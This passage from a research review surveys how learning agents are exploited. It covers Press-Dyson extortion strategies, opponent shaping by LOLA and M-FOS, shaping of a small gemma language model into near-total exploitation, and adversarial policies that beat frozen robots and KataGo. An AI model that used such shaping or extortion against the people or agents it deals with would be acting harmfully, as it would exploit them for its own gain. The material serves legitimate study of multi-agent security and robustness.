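The opponent's Stackelberg value is 0, because the learner prefers Right whenever the opponent might play Up. But playing Left against Up lowers the learner's payoff by only 0.01. If the opponent always plays Up and the learner plays Left half the time, the learner's regret averages only 0.005 per round, yet the opponent's payoff averages 0.5. If Exp3 were set up for payoffs between 0 and 1, its bound on average regret would fall to 0.005 only after about 380,000 rounds. The learner loses little, so this matters mainly if its owner wants to limit the opponent's payoff.

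### Regret when the opponent reacts

Regret compares what the learner earned with what another action would have earned against the moves the opponent actually made. But the opponent might have moved differently if the learner had acted differently. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) therefore proposes policy regret, which compares the learner's earnings with what it would have earned by playing a single action from the start, with the opponent reacting to that action.

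The two measures can conflict. Suppose a seller in the pricing game faces a rival that starts with the high price and then copies the seller's previous price. If the seller always charges the high price, it earns 3 per round. Its ordinary regret is 1 per round, because the low price would have earned 4 against the same moves by the rival. But its policy regret is zero in the long run, because always charging the low price would have earned 4 once and 1 from then on. If the seller always charges the low price instead, its ordinary regret is zero in the long run and its policy regret is 2 per round. A no-regret rule will therefore end up at the low price and earn about a third of what it would have earned by always charging the high price.

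Arora and colleagues prove that when a learner sees only its own payoffs, no learning rule can guarantee that its average policy regret per round will approach zero against every opponent with unlimited memory. For example, an opponent might punish the learner forever for its first move, whatever the learner does later.

If the opponent remembers only a limited number of rounds, a simple change to the learner is enough. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) describes a learner that groups the rounds into blocks longer than the opponent's memory and treats each block as one round of an ordinary no-regret rule. Against the copying rival, a learner with blocks of ten rounds would earn at least 27 in a block at the high price, even if the rival started that block with the low price. It would earn at most 13 in a block at the low price, so it would soon settle on the high price. Grouping the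 rounds makes learning slower, but Arora and colleagues extend the method to swap regret.

Blocks help a learner connect a refusal with a punishment that comes a few rounds later, which makes the learner easier to extort. But they also make it try refusing many times in a row. Suppose Christiano's extorter gives up for good after ten consecutive refusals. In a block of 100 demands, paying every time costs $10,000, while refusing every time costs $1,500 and ends the extortion. A target that refused one demand in ten at random would almost never discover that refusing can end the extortion, but a target that used long blocks would discover it in the first block in which it refused. The general guarantee doesn't cover this case, because an extorter that gives up for good effectively has unlimited memory.

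### Copying the better-paid player

Imitation offers a different kind of protection. Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper studied a rule called "imitate-if-better" in *Unbeatable imitation* (2012). After each round, the imitator copies the opponent's action if the opponent earned more, and otherwise repeats its own. The imitator has to see the opponent's action and payoff, but it does not plan, randomise or keep estimates. The paper's earlier version (2010) explains that the idea came from an experiment in which people easily beat every computer opponent except the one that imitated.

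The results apply to symmetric games, in which both players have the same actions and payoffs. They limit how far an opponent can get ahead of the imitator in total payoff, even if the opponent is endlessly patient and knows the rule and the imitator's first action. Imitation is "essentially unbeatable" if the opponent's total lead can never exceed the largest lead possible in a single round.

This is true of every symmetric game with two actions. In the pricing game, a rival can get ahead only by charging the low price while the imitator charges the high one. That gives the rival a lead of 4, and the imitator then copies the low price. The rival cannot get the imitator to raise its price again, because a rival that returns to the high price earns less than the imitator. Its total lead therefore stays at 4 however long they play, whereas the rival that steered the Q-learner gained about 2.5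 on it every round.

In rock-paper-scissors, by contrast, the opponent can beat the imitator every round. If the imitator starts with rock, the opponent plays paper. The imitator then copies paper, so the opponent plays scissors, and then rock. Duersch and colleagues call this a money pump, meaning that the opponent's lead grows without limit. They prove that a symmetric game with finitely many actions has a money pump if and only if it contains a set of actions in which every action loses to another action in the set, where losing means earning less than the other player in that round.

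*When is tit-for-tat unbeatable?* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2013) shows that in many games without such cycles, called exact potential games, every action can be given a score so that a player's lead in a round equals the difference between the two players' scores. When the opponent gains a lead, the imitator copies the opponent's higher-scoring action, which raises the imitator's score by the size of that lead. Scores have a maximum, so the opponent's gains cannot continue indefinitely. Rock, paper and scissors cannot have such scores, because each would have to score higher than the one it beats. Exact potential games include standard examples of price competition, public goods games and Cournot duopoly, in which two firms choose how much to produce.

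Tit-for-tat is essentially unbeatable in exactly these games, while imitate-if-better is also safe in some others. Duersch and colleagues give an example with actions A, B and C, in which C beats A by 1 and B by 10, and A beats B by 1. An opponent who repeatedly plays A, B and C in turn against a tit-for-tat player loses two rounds by 1 and wins the third by 10, for a net lead of 8 every three rounds. A player that imitates only when the opponent did better stays on C once it gets there.

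Later papers extend these results. *Unexploitable games and unbeatable strategies* (2022) identifies symmetric games with many players in which imitation is unbeatable. In the remaining games, the other players can beat an imitator if players who choose different actions never earn the same amount. *Unbeatable imitation of a friend* (2025) gives an exact condition under which a player can safely copy a counterpart in the same role, including in asymmetric games.

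Imitation is consistent with the result about deterministic rules because it limits the opponent's lead, not the imitator's regret. The guarantee also does not cover matching pennies, which is not a symmetric game. Even when the lead is small, both players can lose heavily. In Chicken, an imitator facing a driver who always goes straight falls behind by 2 in the first round, then copies the driver and crashes in every later round. Each player loses 10 per crash, when the imitator could have lost only 1 by swerving. An opponent that foresees this and cares about its own payoff will do better to swerve, so imitation can deter a bully that a no-regret learner would give in to. But if the bully never changes its behaviour, the no-regret learner is much better off.

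## Extortion strategies and opponent shaping in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Tit-for-tat keeps the two players' scores level in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that related strategies let one player gain a fixed multiple of what the other gains. Their extorter can punish a refusal using only the game's two ordinary moves, whereas Christiano's needed some outside harm, such as a cyberattack.

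### How a strategy can fix the ratio of gains

In Press and Dyson's examples, each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator 0.

A memory-one strategy depends only on the outcome of the previous round. There are four possible outcomes, so the strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating next: p₁ after both players cooperated, p₂ after only the opponent defected, p₃ after only the player itself defected, and p₄ after both defected. Tit-for-tat is (1, 0, 1, 0).

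Suppose an extorter uses such a strategy. In each round, we can compare the probability that it will cooperate next with whether it cooperated this time, counting 1 for yes and 0 for no. The difference is p₁ − 1 after mutual cooperation, p₂ − 1 if only the target defected, p₃ if only the extorter defected, and p₄ after mutual defection. On average, these differences add up to the change in the extorter's chance of cooperating since the first round, which can't exceed 1 in either direction. Over a long game, their average must therefore approach zero:

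(p₁ − 1) × v₁ + (p₂ − 1) × v₂ + p₃ × v₃ + p₄ × v₄ = 0

where v₁ to v₄ are the shares of rounds with each outcome. The extorter can choose its probabilities so that the difference after every round equals

φ × [(extorter's payoff − 1) − 3 × (target's payoff − 1)]

Because the differences average zero, the bracket does too, so

extorter's average − 1 = 3 × (target's average − 1)

Both gains are measured from 1, the payoff for mutual defection. The extorter's gain is three times the target's, and this multiple is called the extortion factor. The constant φ must be small enough to keep all the probabilities between 0 and 1, which here means at most 1/13. Press and Dyson use the midpoint of the range, 1/26.

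| Last round | Extorter's payoff | Target's payoff | Bracket | Extorter's chance of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3 | 3 | −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| Only the target defected | 0 | 5 | −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| Only the extorter defected | 5 | 0 | 7 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Press and Dyson reached the same result by finding a determinant that the extorter can force to zero, so they called these zero-determinant strategies.

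The argument does not depend on the target's strategy, so the relation holds whether the target learns, plans or plays at random, however much it remembers and however quickly it changes its play. Over 1,000 rounds, the expected scores can deviate from the relation by at most 0.026. The target can only affect how large both gains are.

| Target's play | Extorter's average | Target's average |
|---|---|---|
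| Always defects | 1 | 1 |
| Cooperates half the time, at random | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Always cooperates | 3.73 | 1.91 |

The target does best by always cooperating, even though the extorter then defects in 4 of every 11 rounds. As the extortion factor grows, the extorter's best score approaches 4.33 and the target's falls toward 1, so the target has almost no reason to cooperate.

Other strategies in this family fix the opponent's average score. A player that cooperates with probabilities 3/4, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 holds its opponent to an average of 2, whatever the opponent does. Other probabilities can fix the opponent's score anywhere from 1 to 3, but no player can fix its own score this way. Press and Dyson point out that by slowly switching between such strategies, a player could reward its opponent for any property of the opponent's last 1,000 moves. The player would then have nearly the same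 power as the attacker that Jun and colleagues studied, which altered a program's rewards directly.

### Targets that adapt and targets that refuse

Press and Dyson call a target "evolutionary" if it adjusts its strategy to raise its own score and ignores the extorter's score and strategy. A policy-gradient learner fits this definition. The evolutionary game theorists Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak objected to the word in *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012), an online discussion of the paper. They said that such a player only adapts, because evolution requires a population.

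In simulations with an extortion factor of 5, the target made many small changes to its strategy, each of which raised its score. It ended up cooperating fully in all ten runs that Press and Dyson show and in many more that they tried. The extorter then earned 3.94 and the target 1.59. Press and Dyson did not prove that the target always ends up cooperating fully.

The target in these simulations compared the long-run scores of whole strategies, which not every model-free agent can do. After mutual defection, the extorter never cooperates first, so the target has to cooperate and accept a payoff of 0 instead of 1 at least once. Even then, the extorter cooperates in the next round with a probability of only 7/26. A learner that credits each payoff only to its latest move could easily miss the link between its own cooperation and its opponent's later cooperation, as Littman and Stone's stateless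 Q-learner did against Godfather.

In Press and Dyson's sense, a target with a theory of mind treats the extorter as a player that may change its strategy in response to what the target does. The game then resembles an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can reject it, leaving both with nothing. With an extortion factor of 3, a target that defects instead of cooperating loses 0.91 per round, and the extorter loses 2.73. If the extorter gives in after ten rounds and both players then cooperate, the target recovers its loss within nine more rounds.

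Refusal cannot succeed if the extorter has fixed its strategy and, as Press and Dyson put it, "gone to lunch". A planner with a perfect model of a fixed extorter would cooperate in every round, as the adaptive target eventually does. As with Christiano's manipulator, planning helps only if the extorter might give in and the planner's model includes that possibility.

Extorters do badly against one another. If each demands three times the other's gain, both demands can be met only if each scores 1. Sigmund and Nowak note that this limits extortion in an evolving population, where a successful strategy spreads and so meets itself more often. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) finds that zero-determinant strategies evolve into less coercive ones. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) concludes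 that extortion can still work between species, for example when a host exploits organisms that live inside it.

The mix of opponents matters in tournaments as well. *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024) compared 195 strategies in thousands of computer tournaments and found none that did well in every setting. Extortion is most useful to a player that reliably meets opponents that adapt, and many machine learning methods produce such opponents.

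### LOLA and the learning step

Press and Dyson found their extortion strategies with algebra. Opponent shaping instead trains an agent to influence how its opponents learn, so the agent may discover extortion on its own.

An early method was LOLA, which Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, believed to be the first designed to shape other agents' learning. They compared it with a naive learner, which changes its policy in whatever direction raises its own expected payoff and treats the opponent's policy as fixed. LOLA instead considers the payoff that it would get after the opponent's next learning step. If each player's policy depends on a single number, θ₁ for the LOLA agent and θ₂ for its opponent, the update is

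change in θ₁ = δ × ∂V₁/∂θ₁ + δη × ∂V₁/∂θ₂ × ∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂

where V₁ and V₂ are the players' expected payoffs, and δ and η set the size of their learning steps. A naive learner uses only the first term. The second multiplies how much the agent would gain from a change in the opponent's policy by how much the agent's own policy affects the direction in which the opponent learns.

In a single round of the earlier pricing game, the added term is zero. The low price earns the opponent 1 more whatever the agent does, so the agent cannot influence what the opponent learns. In a repeated game, the agent can make its moves depend on the opponent's last move. If the agent cooperates more often after the opponent cooperates, cooperation becomes more profitable for the opponent, and the opponent's next learning step will favour cooperation.

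Foerster and colleagues did 50 training runs on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Pairs of naive learners ended up defecting, while pairs of LOLA agents learned something close to tit-for-tat. LOLA also earned the highest average payoff in a tournament against other learning methods.

LOLA has an opponent model, because it represents how the other player learns. The basic version also needs to know the opponent's policy, although Foerster and colleagues tested a version that estimates this policy from the opponent's behaviour. LOLA looks ahead only when it updates, and only by one learning step. It assumes that the opponent is a naive learner, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", since each agent assumes it can shape the other without adapting in return.

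### A model-free exploiter

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) introduced M-FOS, a successor to LOLA that does not use a model of how the opponent learns. It treats shaping as a "meta-game" in which each step is a whole episode of the prisoner's dilemma. At each step, M-FOS chooses the policy it will use for the next episode, and its reward is what that policy earns. The opponent updates its own policy between episodes. After 100 steps, the trial ends and a new one begins with fresh policies for both players.

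M-FOS treats the opponent's learning as part of how the environment changes, so ordinary model-free methods can train it to maximise its reward over the whole trial. This training favours choices that lower M-FOS's reward in one episode but lead the opponent to learn behaviour that raises it later. M-FOS doesn't simulate the opponent's next update during training or play.

Lu and colleagues report that M-FOS learned zero-determinant extortion against naive learners, and believed it was the first method to do so. According to the survey *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), M-FOS first trained the learner to cooperate, then switched between extortion and outright defection, which made the learner's behaviour oscillate. The survey also reports that M-FOS scored higher than it would have under mutual cooperation, even against LOLA.

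A model-free agent can therefore be the exploiter. But M-FOS had two advantages in the prisoner's dilemma that a real exploiter might lack. It saw the opponent's full policy from the previous episode, not just its moves. It could also train against an opponent that was reset in every trial, whereas a mistake with a single real target might be hard to undo.

Two M-FOS agents learned to cooperate when they trained together. To make this happen reliably, Lu and colleagues first paired the agents only with naive learners, then gradually replaced the naive learners with other M-FOS agents. The agents had therefore learned to exploit naive learners before they had to play each other.

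### Extortion of agents that adapt in context

LOLA and M-FOS influence opponents that change their policies between episodes, but a sequence model with frozen weights can still adapt within an episode. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) tested whether this adaptation also makes an agent vulnerable to extortion.

Their agents played the prisoner's dilemma in episodes of 100 rounds. Each player got 1 point for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. If only one defected, it got 2 points and the other lost 1. In the main experiment, each agent played half its episodes against another learning agent and half against a fixed memory-one player with randomly chosen cooperation probabilities. The agent had to infer from its opponent's moves which kind it was facing.

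Weis and colleagues compared two learning methods that used similar recurrent networks. Advantage actor-critic (A2C) is a standard policy-gradient method. Predictive policy improvement (PPI), which the paper introduces, is a planning method. It trains the network to predict actions, observations and rewards, including the opponent's moves. Before each move, PPI uses these predictions to simulate 15 rounds ahead, then raises the probability of actions that led to higher simulated rewards.

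Both methods learned to cooperate with other learning agents in the main experiment, which Weis and colleagues repeated with ten random seeds. To explain why, they broke the process into steps and tested each separately, with ten seeds for PPI and five for A2C.

| Training | PPI, which plans | A2C, which is model-free |
|---|---|---|
| Only against random fixed players | Learned to find the best response within an episode | Same |
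| New agent against a frozen agent from the row above | Extorted it, earning about 0.9 | Exploited it, earning about 1.25 |
| Two of these exploiters against each other | Learned to cooperate | Moved toward cooperation, but some pairs later returned to defection |
| Mixed opponents, as in the main experiment | Learned to cooperate | Learned to cooperate |
| Mixed opponents, with each opponent identified in advance | Defected | Defected |
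| Only against another learning agent | Defected | Defected |

The frozen agents were exploitable because they had learned to look for the best response to each opponent they met. An extorter can make cooperation the best response while keeping most of the benefit. Planning did not prevent this exploitation. The frozen PPI agent had trained only against opponents with fixed strategies, so it had no experience of an opponent that might offer better terms if the agent refused.

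The model-free exploiter (A2C) earned more than the planning one (PPI). With these payoffs, a zero-determinant strategy with an extortion factor of 3 would earn about 1.29 from a target that always cooperates, slightly more than the A2C exploiter earned. The PPI exploiter earned less than it would have from mutual cooperation, but still more than its target. Weis and colleagues suggest that either the frozen PPI agent was harder to exploit or A2C found a better way to exploit its target. Each exploiter faced only a target trained by its own method, so the results don't show which explanation is right. The PPI exploiter's play looked like regular extortion, while the A2C exploiter's was irregular and may have relied on weaknesses specific to its target.

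Two of Press and Dyson's fixed extorters playing each other would end up defecting forever, because neither cooperates after mutual defection. The exploiters in this experiment could respond to each other. Within an episode, each one's attempt at extortion gave the other a reason to cooperate more, and further training strengthened this tendency. Some A2C pairs later returned to defection, which Weis and colleagues attribute to unstable training.

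The two tests that ended in defection support this explanation. In one, each agent trained only against one other learner. In the other, each agent was told at the start what kind of opponent it faced. Agents in both tests had no need to infer their opponent's type, so they did not learn to adapt to its behavior, and neither agent could shape the other. Both earned 0 per round instead of 1. The adaptation that exposes an agent to extortion therefore also made cooperation possible.

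### Shaping a language model

Opponent shaping also works on small language models that keep training as they play. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) used two copies of gemma-2-2b-it, an open model with about two billion parameters. Each copy chose its move by producing a single token, such as "C" or "D", without writing out any reasoning first.

One copy, the naive learner, updated its weights after every episode of 20 rounds. Its prompt described the game and gave the result of the last round. The other copy, the shaper, updated only after a trial of five episodes, to increase its total reward over the trial. Its prompt also included a running count of each outcome, so it could detect signs of the learner's changing behaviour across episodes. Both copies trained with the same model-free method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

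The prisoner's dilemma used the same payoffs as the earlier pricing game, so a lone defector earned 4. In Chicken, each player earned 2 if both swerved and lost 5 if they crashed. If only one swerved, it earned 1 and the other earned 3. The table gives average payoffs per round after training, over five seeds (ten for two naive learners in Chicken).

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its opponent |
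|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 and 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 and 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |

The result for the prisoner's dilemma goes beyond extortion. With these payoffs, Press and Dyson's formula limits a zero-determinant extorter to about 3.67 per round, and a target that responds well always gets at least 1. Here the opponent would have earned far more by defecting. The scores imply that it defected in at most about 1 percent of rounds, so it probably had little recent experience of what defection would earn. This is closer to steering a Q-learner's estimates than to offering a deal the target has reason to accept.

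During training, the shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the opponent cooperating, and finally reduced it slowly until the shaper was taking nearly everything. In matching pennies, the opponent still played heads about half the time, but the shaper matched it in almost every round, so the opponent's moves must have become predictable from the information in the shaper's prompt. In Chicken, the shaper got only what the Bully strategy would have earned, and the opponent was right to swerve.

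Garcia Segura and colleagues checked whether the extra information alone explained the results. They gave one of two naive learners a count of the outcomes so far in each episode, but did not train it over whole trials. Both players still earned 1 in the prisoner's dilemma and about 0 in matching pennies. In Chicken, the better-informed player did well at first, but lost its advantage when they changed the opponent's action labels, which also changed the opponent's initial tendencies. The shaper won with either set of labels.

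Neither model explicitly planned, and both began as copies of the same network. The main difference was that the shaper learned from the results of whole trials, which included the effects of its play on the opponent's later behaviour. Exploiting a learner may therefore require training over a longer horizon than the learner does, but not simulating what the learner will do.

Shaping could also help both players. In a Stag Hunt, two naive learners averaged 1.30 each, because most pairs settled on hunting hares. When one player was a shaper, both hunted the stag and earned 3.96.

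### How far these games generalise

These experiments were simpler than most real conflicts. The two players each had two moves and fixed payoffs, and neither could leave. A seller or a negotiator can often deal with someone else, which limits how bad an extorter's terms can be. Press and Dyson's relation also holds only approximately in short games. With the probabilities in their example, the error over 20 rounds can be as large as 1.3, compared with a gain of 0.91 for a target that always cooperates.

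There is some evidence from larger games. Lu and colleagues tested M-FOS in the Coin Game, in which two players move around a small grid collecting coins, and a player loses 2 points when the other takes a coin of their colour. M-FOS shaped naive learners even though its input in this game was only the record of past play, not the opponent's policy. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) simplified the method to handle more complex games.

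Garcia Segura and colleagues caution that they tested one small model, which could not use language to negotiate or signal its intentions. They don't know whether larger models would be harder to shape or better at shaping others. They also adjusted the shaper's training settings for different games and opponents, which an exploiter with only one chance at a target could not do.

The target in their experiment also updated its weights after every 20 rounds with the same opponent. A deployed model with frozen weights could not be shaped this way, though it might still be vulnerable to the in-context extortion that Weis and colleagues found.

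## Fixed policies, adversarial opponents and the effect of search

Freezing a policy before deployment stops opponents from manipulating how it learns. Opponents can't change a frozen policy's estimates, so they gain nothing by giving up payoff to teach it something.

But a frozen policy also gives an attacker a target that holds still. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, describe how this changes the attacker's problem. Suppose the game is in state s, the attacker takes action a, and the victim takes action b with a fixed probability π(b | s). The attacker then faces these chances of reaching each next state s′:

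P(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π(b | s) × T(s′ | s, a, b)

where T stands for the rules of the game. The formula leaves no room for the victim to change, so the victim is now part of the environment, and the attacker has an ordinary single-agent learning problem. The assumption that other agents keep their policies fixed, which exposed Q-learners to manipulation, is correct for someone attacking a frozen policy.

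The attacker doesn't need to see the victim's code or weights, because it can learn a good response by playing against the victim and observing the results. Gleave and colleagues add that developers of safety-critical systems normally freeze a model after testing it, so that retraining cannot introduce new faults.

### Minimax-Q and the need for random play

An early learning method for such settings came from Littman (1994), in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Littman objected to treating other agents as fixed parts of the environment and proposed a version of Q-learning, called minimax-Q, for two players with opposed goals. It keeps an estimate q(s, a, o) for each combination of its own action a and the opponent's action o. It values a state at

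max_π min_o Σ_a π(a) × q(s, a, o)

which is the most that any mixture π of its actions can guarantee there, whatever the opponent does. To play, it uses that mixture. The method has to observe the opponent's actions, but it doesn't simulate future moves.

Suppose a striker taking a penalty has these chances of scoring.

| | Keeper goes left | Keeper goes right |
|---|---|---|
| **Shoot left** | 0.4 | 0.9 |
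| **Shoot right** | 0.8 | 0.3 |

An ordinary Q-learner that practises against a keeper who picks a side at random will learn that shooting left succeeds with probability 0.65 and shooting right with probability 0.55. If it then stops learning and always takes the action with the higher estimate, it will shoot left every time. A new keeper can discover this and always go left, which cuts the striker's success rate to 0.4. Minimax-Q would shoot left half the time and score with probability 0.6 against any keeper. However, against a weak keeper who always goes right, it would miss out on the 0.9 success rate of always shooting left.

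Littman tried minimax-Q on a simple version of soccer in which the optimal policy is random. He tested the trained policies partly by training challengers to beat them. In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, he says the results showed advantages over standard Q-learning.

### Adversarial policies against simulated robots

The striker's weakness is easy to find because there are only two places to shoot. Gleave and colleagues looked for weaknesses in neural networks that controlled simulated robots. Other researchers had trained these networks by self-play, against old versions of their opponents, for at least 680 million time steps. Gleave and colleagues froze the networks and trained attackers against them for 20 million time steps with PPO, a model-free method.

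In one game, a humanoid runner tries to get past a blocker and reach a finish line. The normal blocker stopped the runner in 47 percent of games, and the trained attacker stopped it in 86 percent. The attacker never stood up. It lay on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner lost control of its movements.

To check whether the attacker was winning by getting in the way, Gleave and colleagues hid its position from the runner, which instead saw a blocker standing at a typical starting point. The runner then won 99 percent of its games against the attacker, so the attacker had been winning through what the runner saw. Against the normal blocker, hiding the position increased the runner's losses from 47 to 78 percent of games.

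The attacker had found a particular kind of unfamiliar behaviour that made the runner fail. Unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the result, because a blocker that moved at random and one that lay limp each won less than 1 percent of their games.

The method was less reliable in a sumo game, where a player that falls over loses. The attacker knelt in the middle of the ring, and one victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88 percent of games. Against two other victims, the attacker won only 62 and 45 percent of games, fewer than ordinary opponents won. Victims with simpler four-legged bodies were also much less vulnerable, perhaps because the attacker could vary less of what they observed.

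Further training protected a victim against the attacker it had trained against. When Gleave and colleagues repeated the attack, they found a new attacker that beat the retrained victim, this time by physically interfering with it.

### How an attacker beats KataGo

Neither side planned in the robot games, so those games don't show whether a victim that looks ahead would avoid such traps. Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) using KataGo, a Go program that can play with or without search. In Go, two players take turns placing stones to surround territory. A player captures a group of the opponent's stones by occupying all the empty points next to it.

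KataGo's network gives a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the chance of winning. When search is on, KataGo uses both to explore continuations before it moves. The number of "visits" per move measures how much it searches.

Wang and colleagues trained an attacker that also searches, with 600 visits per move. An ordinary Go program searches as if its opponent would choose moves the same way it does. Their attacker's search instead used KataGo's own network to choose KataGo's moves, which matched KataGo almost exactly when KataGo played without search. The attacker could run the network on any position but couldn't see its weights. It began with a random network, learned only from its own moves, and played early, weak versions of KataGo before moving on to stronger ones as it improved. Later in training, KataGo also searched, eventually with 131,072 visits per move.

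Wang and colleagues' first attacker beat KataGo without search in 99.9 percent of games, after using only 0.13 percent of the computation that went into training KataGo. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the rules used for computer Go. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing until doing so could no longer affect the result, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

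Repeating the training against the patched program produced a different attack. The new attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99 percent for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. Training this attacker took 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo. The attacker plays Go badly in general, and human amateurs beat it.

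### What search adds

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

The restriction on passing applied to KataGo only in the first two rows of the table. It made little difference at 4,096 visits, since the attacker won 97.3 percent of games without it. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take over an hour per move even on expensive home computers.

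These win rates give a lower limit on KataGo's exploitability, since a better attacker might win more often. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and the players take each colour equally often, an optimal player would average at least 0 against anyone. KataGo averages −1 without search and −0.44 with ten million visits, so its exploitability is at least 1 and 0.44 respectively.

The last two rows are based on 50 games each. With so few games, a result of 72 percent is consistent with a true win rate of about 58 to 84 percent, so the decline between one million and ten million visits could be due to chance. The decline from 100 percent is too large to be due to chance.

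Search also helped the victim in a separate experiment, in which Timbers and colleagues attacked a replica of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program whose training method was the basis for KataGo's. According to Wang and colleagues, the attack won 90 percent of games when AlphaZero played without search and 65 percent when it used 800 visits per move, a setting at which they judged it to be at least as strong as a top-200 professional. The two studies used different attackers and victims, so the size of the decline in one is weak evidence about the other.

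Part of the benefit of search may come from the attacker's errors rather than the victim's foresight. The attacker predicts KataGo's moves as if KataGo didn't search, so its predictions get worse when KataGo does. With the early-passing attack, the attacker's win rate fell to 15 percent when KataGo used eight visits. When the attacker simulated KataGo's search in full, it won 88 percent of games. Full simulation multiplies the attacker's computation by the victim's number of visits, so Wang and colleagues could not use it against a KataGo that searched heavily. The attacker's 72 percent win rate at ten million visits might have been higher with full simulation.

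We also can't infer from the comparison how a purely model-free player would have done, because KataGo's network learned from its own tree search. A Go network trained without any search might have more, fewer or different weaknesses.

Search has trouble with the ring attack because it relies on the network that evaluates the ring incorrectly. KataGo can rarely search to the end of the game, so it uses the network to evaluate positions a few moves ahead. If the network rates the ring as safe in all of them, searching more of them doesn't reveal the danger. Search corrects the mistake only when it gets close enough to the capture for the network to evaluate the ring correctly. It also explores mainly the moves to which the network assigns high probability, and the network predicts the opponent's moves as if the opponent played like itself.

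Once someone has found the weakness, exploiting it doesn't require a copy of the network. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied the attacking program's games and learned to use the strategy without help from a computer. He won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, and also beat KataGo when it used 100,000 visits per move. Other people have since used the strategy against several other strong Go programs.

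### Defending Go programs

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 percent of its self-play games from positions where a ring attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against KataGo, even with KataGo limited to 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the defended versions, and it won 47 percent of games at 4,096 visits and 17.5 percent at 100,000 visits, though they played only 40 games at the higher setting.

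*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. One ran nine rounds of training in which an attacker looked for a new weakness and KataGo then learned to resist it. The other used a different type of network. KataGo's convolutional network builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, and its developer had suggested that this might explain why it misjudges large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a new Go program with a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

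The table shows how new attackers did against each defence. All the results except the first are from Tseng and colleagues.

| Defended program | Attack | Program's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
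| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer program | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The gift attack gets KataGo to give away two stones needlessly. KataGo then needs to capture one stone back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids that capture. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its input marks the moves it forbids.

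After nine rounds of defensive training, KataGo was harder to beat. The separately trained attacker, which was trained with less than 5 percent of the computation used to train the defended program, won most games when KataGo searched with 512 visits but almost none at 4,096. Against undefended KataGo, the original ring attack had quickly been adapted to work at high levels of search. Defensive training and search may therefore work better together than either does alone. But the last attacker in the series, which was trained for longer, still won 42 percent of games at 65,536 visits.

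The ring attacks differed in the size and position of the ring and in the stones inside it. People can handle all of these variations about equally well, but training KataGo against one did not reliably protect it from the next. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any particular attack takes little computation, so a program that trained against enough different attacks might become safe. The main obstacle was finding new attacks, which took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them.

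They suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only opponents of its own strength and style may never encounter the positions that would expose its mistakes about rings. Their result with the transformer fits this explanation, although they don't rule out that a much deeper transformer or another design would help.

Tseng and colleagues also suggest letting the program keep updating while attackers look for a weakness. This would give up the protection against manipulation that freezing offers. A no-regret rule would limit this risk in a zero-sum game, but the known guarantees apply to learners with far fewer choices than the possible strategies in Go.

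### Training a model-free policy towards equilibrium

In a two-player zero-sum game, a policy that forms part of a Nash equilibrium has zero exploitability, even if the opponent knows exactly how it works. Some developers train game-playing programs for this directly, as Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) did with DeepNash in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. In Stratego, each player arranges 40 pieces of different ranks and tries to capture the other's flag. A piece's rank stays hidden until it meets an enemy piece, so bluffing matters. DeepNash does not search during training or play.

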